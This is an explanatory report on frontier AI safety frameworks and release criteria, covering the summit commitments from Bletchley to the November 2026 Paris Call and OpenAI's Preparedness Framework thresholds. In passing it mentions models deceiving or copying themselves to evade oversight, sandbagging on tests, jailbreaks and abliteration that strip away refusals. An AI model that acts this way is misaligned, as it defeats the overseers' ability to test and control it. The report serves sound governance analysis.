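# Self-set release criteria for frontier AI models: what developers have promised since the 2023 Bletchley summit, and how far the promises constrain them

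## What are release criteria, and how did companies come to write their own?

A release criterion is a condition that an AI company says a model must meet before people outside the company may use it. Companies write such conditions for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The conditions mostly concern a short list of severe harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. They appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will assess and limit severe risks. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve of these, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

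No law required the first frameworks, and the companies mostly chose their own limits, tests and remedies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) rates the frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management now in use, but finds that they differ considerably in scope and in how enforceable they are.

### What releasing a model means

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, so types of release differ largely in who holds the weights.

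With a public chat product such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the model's weights. The model runs on servers the company controls, so the company can log conversations, block requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. A programming interface (API) works similarly, but the customer's software sends the requests, so other firms can build products on the model without having a copy of it. Some interfaces also let customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples, which can weaken its safety training. In a limited release, only selected users get access, or the company withholds the most dangerous capabilities. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic gave the example of biological capabilities that could help cancer research but could also do harm, which might be made available only to a small group of vetted researchers.

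The other course is to publish the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model or stop them from removing its safeguards, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Several of the paper's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, and the paper devotes a chapter to the benefits of openness, including that outsiders can inspect the model and organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises. People who download a model cannot always run it, however. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its model Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

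A company can use these forms of release one after another. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers and published the weights eleven days later. In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published its largest version 264 days later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) favours staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards before publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

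Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, often begins before release. Even at this stage, an employee may misuse the model or a thief may steal it. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished between deployment risks, which come from using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely having one. It applied its deployment measures to both internal and external use.

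### The novice and the biological weapon

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses at length the concern that such a model could supply scarce expertise. Some biological weapons need only a modest budget and no especially rare materials, but few people know how to make them, and very few of those people want to. A model that could coach a beginner through the work, looking at photographs and diagnosing what had gone wrong, would give anyone with access to it an expert adviser.

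A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger requirements once a model reaches it. The Carnegie version, which is unusually concrete, is based on a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

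Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, run a second model that monitors conversations for signs of weapons work, restrict who gets an account, and protect the weights from theft. Users still find jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. The risk that remains with all the safeguards working is the residual risk, and a company that releases the model is in effect deciding that this risk is tolerable. That decision is usually a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues point out that safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk like those in aviation or nuclear power.

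Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk that a release adds to what models already available elsewhere have created. If a rival published the weights of an equally able model last month, a novice can already get help from that model, and a second one adds little. This reasoning has some merit. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, it shortened any advantage that a single American laboratory could have gained by withholding a comparable model, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues.

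Anthropic rejected this reasoning in 2023. It measured its models against search engines and textbooks and left other companies' language models out of the baseline because it feared a "race to the bottom". If each developer may point to the others, the baseline rises with every release and nobody ever exceeds it. OpenAI got a similar effect in the framework that METR reviewed in December 2025, by comparing the help a novice would get from the model with the help available from the tools of 2021. A developer could accept both the argument from marginal risk and Anthropic's, since the first is about what one company's restraint achieves and the second is about what happens to the standard when every company makes the first argument.

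The basic rule of a safety framework is that if a model reaches threshold T, safeguards S must be in place before step D. This is usually called an if-then commitment. Step D need not be public release, and what counts as adequate S depends on it. For the model that could coach a novice, the Carnegie Endowment primer proposes that before the company deploys it, a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice out of it. Before the company even stores the model, its security must make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the weights. If D is publishing the weights, there may be no adequate S. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that a model this dangerous might be unable to pass the company's safeguard tests if its weights were published, because people who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

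If S is not ready, the company has to wait. A promise to stop developing or releasing models in that case is called a pause commitment. Not every framework contains the whole rule. METR found some deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but only nine had capability thresholds and only nine had conditions for halting deployment. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks had neither thresholds nor halting conditions.

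People who disagree about when, or whether, AI models will become dangerous can accept the same conditional commitment, because it requires safeguards only once tests find a dangerous capability. Until then, developers only have to run the tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes this case, provided that the tests are accurate enough. If they miss a dangerous capability, the commitment won't require safeguards even though they are needed.

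### Why the capability test comes first

Developers test what a model can do without its safeguards, even though customers will only use it with them. Anthropic gave two reasons for this in 2023. First, a thief who stole the model's weights could remove its refusal training and use the underlying ability. Anthropic estimated that fine-tuning at less than 1 percent of the original training cost would almost certainly be enough. A company that had tested only the refusing version would therefore not know how well it needed to guard the weights. Second, a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability. A model that refuses to answer questions about a pathogen may still be able to answer them, so counting the refusal as a failure can produce a false negative. Testers therefore use fine-tuning, tools and careful prompting to get the best performance they can.

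Capability tests also show which models need strong safeguards, which are expensive and get in the way of legitimate users. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, give a second group only the laboratory, and count how many in each produced the weapon. Nobody can safely run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or far more cheaply with biology exam questions. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to help a novice much, but one that does well needs harder tests because it may still be of little use in a laboratory.

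Testing early also leaves time to act. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to design the tests so that they would raise an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase away from a dangerous ability. If the tests worked as intended, a model that raised no alarm at one test could not reach the dangerous level before the next, because it would need more than a sixfold increase to get there. A year later, however, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish one.

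The second question, whether the safeguards hold, arises only when a model reaches the threshold or comes too close to it. The tester then examines the product as users will meet it, with refusals and monitoring switched on. For its higher-risk models, Anthropic required that world-class experts attack the system for at least many dozens of hours on each subject without extracting seriously useful help. Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks generally follow the same order, with a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied and an analysis of residual risk afterwards. They also report that the capability evaluation often gives no clear answer. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards as a precaution.

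### From the White House promises to the first framework

Companies had made public promises about testing before they had any such rule. On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven of them to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They accepted the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). They would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, including weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. For each significant new model, they would publish its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests, in reports like those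 companies now call system cards. They also promised to research societal risks and develop useful applications such as early cancer detection.

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market, so they did not apply to any product already on sale. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien described this explicit focus on frontier models as notable.

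More seriously, none of the eight commitments specified a test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back. The preamble includes a duty to make sure products are safe before public release, but under the commitments, companies meet that duty by testing and reporting. A company could find that its model gave novices real help with a pathogen, report the finding, release the model anyway and still argue that it had kept its commitments.

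The if-then rule filled this gap, at least on paper. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, and thanked ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano for the framework behind it. A week later, ARC Evals published its own general account, which defines a responsible scaling policy as one that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. According to ARC Evals, a good policy also explains how the developer will test, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it is keeping its promises.

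Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 was for models that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the original policy, Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged another weakness. He told VentureBeat, in *Anthropic's new policy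 takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, that a company that both releases and tests models feels "a temptation to make the tests too easy".

The US government settled for voluntary commitments mainly because the president could summon the companies but only Congress could pass a statute, and Congress had not done so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), told clients that binding rules would take time and that the commitments offered some accountability meanwhile. Michael Depp, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), was less satisfied, observing that the administration had so far produced mostly non-binding statements and would need Congress to go further. The companies meant their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies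 joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

In 2023 there was also no settled test for whether a model could act as the novice's coach, so legislators would have had little to write into a statute. METR argued that companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, and that regulators could later adopt what worked and hire the people who had done it. The Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author had worked with METR on the original idea, outlined a possible path from voluntary policies to industry standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps two years on.

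Neither thought promises would be enough. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it revised the passage after readers worried that it was offering them as a substitute for regulation. It also suggested that a developer might in some circumstances continue past its own limits if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high, had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. The British government took up the general idea under the name "responsible capability scaling" before it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic responded in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

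## What did companies promise at the AI summits?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and they did so on 27 October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A seventh, Inflection, appears in the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The request covered nine areas, including the security of model weights and the auditing of training data. The first area listed was responsible capability scaling, and the government wanted each company to state in its plan whom it would notify when it found a risk.

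The government issued its own list of good practices on the same day and noted that nobody was obliged to enact them. Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then scored six of the companies against its 42 practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave Anthropic 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. The scores are based on a quick reading of what the companies had written and don't measure what they did. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy, the practice most directly relevant to release. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished one.

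### Bletchley, November 2023

No company promised anything in the Bletchley Declaration, so none could break it. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the parties as twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged those developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The parties themselves undertook mainly to cooperate on research and to build their own policies.

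Companies joined a second agreement, on testing. On 2 November the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the seven companies that had made promises at the White House, plus Mistral and xAI. Their joint statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), says that developers and governments should rigorously assess new models before and after deployment. In remarks carried by Rappler, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, explained that only the developers had tested their models until then, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

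The wording is much softer than that. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments "plan" to invest in their capacity to run them. The statement sets no deadline for companies to hand over models and does not require them to wait for the results. A ministerial account published by the UK Parliament goes a little further, recording that companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models and to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment. Even by that account, a company could still release a model after the institute's tests produced an alarming result. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that the deal was not legally binding and that China did not sign it.

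### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made more definite promises by accepting the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies to the list. MLex (2025) identified them as NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models came up earlier, are not on the list.

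AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also reserve the right to change their approach later if they tell the public and give reasons. The eight numbered clauses that follow are voluntary, and no body is responsible for ruling on breaches, but readers can still work out what would breach each clause.

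Under Clause I, a company must assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider the model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. The company chooses the tests. It would plainly breach the clause by releasing a frontier model without assessing it first, but not by doing without outside evaluators, whose results it need only consider "as appropriate".

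Clause II requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether its models have reached them or are getting close. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Governments may contribute as appropriate, but the company decides. It could define a threshold by what the model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. A framework with no thresholds would break this clause. So would one whose thresholds are too vague to test a model against, because the definitions at the end of the text include the requirement that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A very lenient threshold would comply if the company stated and explained it clearly.

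Under clause III, the company describes how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk within the threshold, including security for unreleased model weights. The company again sets its own standard. It would fail to meet the clause if its framework left out safeguards or described ones unrelated to the threshold.

Clause IV comes closer to a release criterion than anything else in the summit texts. Companies must set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and must have a process for going ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The next sentence contains the promise that attracted most attention, which is that in the extreme, companies will commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

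These two sentences set different tests. Suppose the company whose model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon releases it after its own testers conclude that the refusals hold, and outsiders extract the dangerous advice the following week. The company has kept the first promise, which depends on its own assessment, but may have broken the second, which depends on whether safeguards could in fact hold the risk down. Because nobody has been appointed to decide the matter, the first reading is likely to prevail in practice. The clear case of breach is a company that finds the residual risk above its threshold and releases the model anyway. But it could avoid that breach by changing the threshold before release, as long as it published its reasons.

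The remaining clauses require less. Clause V commits companies to keep investing in better assessments and safeguards but sets no amount, so a breach would be hard to show unless a company stopped the work altogether. Clause VI, on internal accountability, requires each company to keep to the first five clauses, review its governance, and assign roles and "sufficient resources", but the company decides what is sufficient. A company with nobody responsible for its framework would still be in breach.

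Clause VII requires public information on how the company is carrying all this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company itself judges when that exception applies. It should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as its home government, as appropriate, so telling neither the public nor the government anything would be hard to defend. Clause VIII asks the company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework, so a company could comply by stating that they take no part.

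The commitments' definition limits them to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A developer some way behind the leaders can therefore argue that the clauses on testing and release do not yet cover its products. That argument is a weak justification for publishing nothing, since every signatory promised to produce a framework.

Supporters of the agreement mostly valued it for what it might lead to. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, praised the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

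### Who published a framework

The promise to publish is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and the evidence is public. Three of the sixteen original signatories had detailed policies before they signed. Most of the others that published did so by the Paris summit in February 2025, according to an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks.

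| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| By the Paris summit, February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver; xAI in draft only |
| By March 2025 | NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

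xAI had replaced its draft by the time of the December 2025 list. NVIDIA was late by weeks at most, and had signed only days before the deadline. So had MiniMax and 01.AI, but they still had nothing to show ten months later. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices, as METR noted. Inflection is the oddest case. When it signed in Seoul, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit.

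METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and twelve in December, which suggests that companies published mainly because of the deadline and felt little pressure to do so once it had passed. There are some signs of activity since. Staff of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, worked on the paper by Tse and colleagues, though a research paper does not commit the company to anything. Mistral came last in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade developers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risk. xAI also received a failing grade, despite having a framework.

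A company can publish a framework without meeting the other clauses. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks contain neither thresholds nor halting conditions, which is hard to reconcile with clause IV in particular.

### Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

The French summit was the natural occasion to compare the frameworks and press the companies that had none, but governments had other priorities by then. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry and that growth should come before safety. The summit's statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists safety alongside topics such as sustainable development, gender equality and intellectual property. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity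 on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes safety researchers who had expected the Bletchley process to continue despite a change of emphasis and were left wondering what would replace it.

India held the next summit in February 2026. Eighty-nine countries, including every G7 member, and the EU endorsed its declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Companies also made new promises there, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

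Under the first of the New Delhi commitments, companies are to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs. The second concerns testing models across languages and cultural settings, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) described both as safety commitments, but they have little to do with holding back a dangerous model, because a company could keep both and still release any model it liked. Nobody had withdrawn or replaced the Seoul promises, but the two summits since then had not added to them.

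### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Macron returned the focus to severe risks on 9 November 2026, at a meeting in the Élysée Palace that about fifty people joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Others could still sign. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but not Sakana AI.

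The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta also stayed out (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only five of the twenty Seoul signatories appear on either list, and Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA are among those missing.

Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators could therefore sign without changing anything. In a much firmer passage, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on the country, because it requires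 nothing where authorities have set no standards.

The companies did accept one obligation to build something the Seoul commitments had not required, mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The obligation covers only operations "within their control", which leaves out weights that other people have already downloaded. For those weights, developers only acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a way of altering a model's weights so that the model stops refusing requests.

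The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not repeat the promise to withhold a model whose risk stays above a threshold. The Call also sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA told The Next Web that it lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents, but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work".

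### The thresholds that governments were to develop

Governments were also meant to help define intolerable risk. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. They aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit, the deadline the companies had accepted for their frameworks. China attended, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

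The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself and adapting without human help. They left for later the harder questions of how much help is too much and what evidence would show that a model could give it.

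Neither the 2025 summit in Paris nor the one in New Delhi produced agreed thresholds. In September 2025 more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on international limits. In the Paris Call of November 2026, governments, researchers and developers committed to "establishing a common framework" for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards and tools, but they set no date for finishing it. They had set themselves a similar task in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

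This delay directly affects the companies' promises because clause II says their thresholds should align with the international agreements their home governments have joined. In the case of a novice using AI to make a biological weapon, the obvious agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapon but doesn't specify how much assistance from an AI model would be intolerable. Each developer has had to set that limit itself.

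## How does OpenAI decide whether a model may be released?

OpenAI sets its limits in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023, less than seven weeks after the Bletchley summit. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at the framework's highest level of danger, so we can now compare the written rules with a hard case.

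The framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in 2023, did not meet these criteria, and the company now handles it through its usage rules. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which it studies but has not set thresholds for. The list also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

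### The High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. In the cybersecurity row below, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have specially protected against attack.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, with the right equipment, carries out unaided the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat |
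| Cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Without human intervention, finds and builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, given only "a high level desired goal", plans and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" |
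| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model has High capability if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by coaching a novice through making a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent", such as by helping an expert invent a more dangerous weapon.

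A model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only tighter security. At the Critical level, the obligations begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". In April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

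### From test scores to a recommendation

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI staff will use them. A change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, can require a new review.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or testing by human experts. The determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it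 does not depend on the scores alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports four tests of whether the model could fix biology laboratory work that had gone wrong. Astra scored 56 percent on a set of virology questions, above an indicative threshold of 31 percent based on what a strong human expert achieves. It also passed a test built on unpublished laboratory procedures, scoring 48 percent against a threshold of 36, but fell short on one built on published procedures, scoring 41 percent against a threshold of 54. On the fourth test, the result depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, below the threshold of 80, but declined to answer many of the others. Counting those refusals as correct, to get a cautious upper bound on what the model knew, raised the score to 90 percent.

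With three of the four results above the threshold, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. It called this a precaution, noting that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative and that laboratory studies could still change its assessment.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list how the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each possibility with safeguards, give evidence of how well those work, and assess the risk that remains. To address misuse, OpenAI can argue that nobody can get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop people before they do unacceptable harm, or that those with access can be trusted. The report must also address the risk that a misaligned model might cause severe harm on its own initiative.

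The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

### Who has the final say

The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms, and may reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

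Only the board can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review a decision and ask for reports, and the board may reverse the decision or order a different course. How well this oversight works depends on what the committee is told and when. In 2023 OpenAI promised to send the board a monthly report and appropriate documents without being asked. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", with reports as necessary.

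OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and can report suspected violations. The company would therefore have an internal record if the chief executive released a model against the group's advice. The framework requires OpenAI to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not to disclose that a release went against the group's advice.

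### How little risk is sufficient?

OpenAI's decision ultimately depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows a larger risk, and OpenAI does not define how much larger. It sets no maximum probability of severe harm and no level of confidence that the Safety Advisory Group must reach.

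For each release, OpenAI staff choose how to measure the effectiveness of each safeguard and what level it must reach. The framework's appendix gives examples of suitable tests, including attacks by experts and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist. If experts attacked the refusals of the model that could coach a novice, and one of them extracted a useful piece of advice after fifty hours, the group could not tell from the framework whether the refusals had passed. Anthropic's 2023 requirement of many dozens of hours of expert attack was also rough, but an outsider could tell whether a model had met it.

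Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection within days of publication, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards mostly state no level of assurance. He still thought it clearly better than its predecessor, with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together and much more attention to misaligned models inside the company. Both judgements seem right, since OpenAI had improved its procedure for reaching a decision but made the standard for that decision less definite.

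### The rule it replaced

The 2023 version had a simpler rule. OpenAI (2023) rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards, called the post-mitigation score, was medium or below in every category. It could develop a model further only if that score was high or below.

OpenAI would have scored a model high if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological threat. The company would then have added refusals and monitoring, and run the same tests again while trying to get around these safeguards. It could have released the model only if the score fell to medium, meaning that the safeguarded model gave meaningful help only to people who were already experts.

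The rule set a limit on residual risk and described it in words that outsiders could argue about, though it left much to judgement and OpenAI called its own risk levels speculative. The 2025 version has no equivalent limit. OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, conceded that almost any new model would be at least medium, but thought the full scale had helped people reason about how dangerous each model was.

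OpenAI had a reasonable case for abandoning the second round of tests, which it now calls a "flawed approach". A model's refusals in a test show little about what a patient attacker could extract from it, and examining each safeguard separately should reveal more. But OpenAI could have made that change and still kept a ceiling by describing what a user must remain unable to do once all the safeguards are in place.

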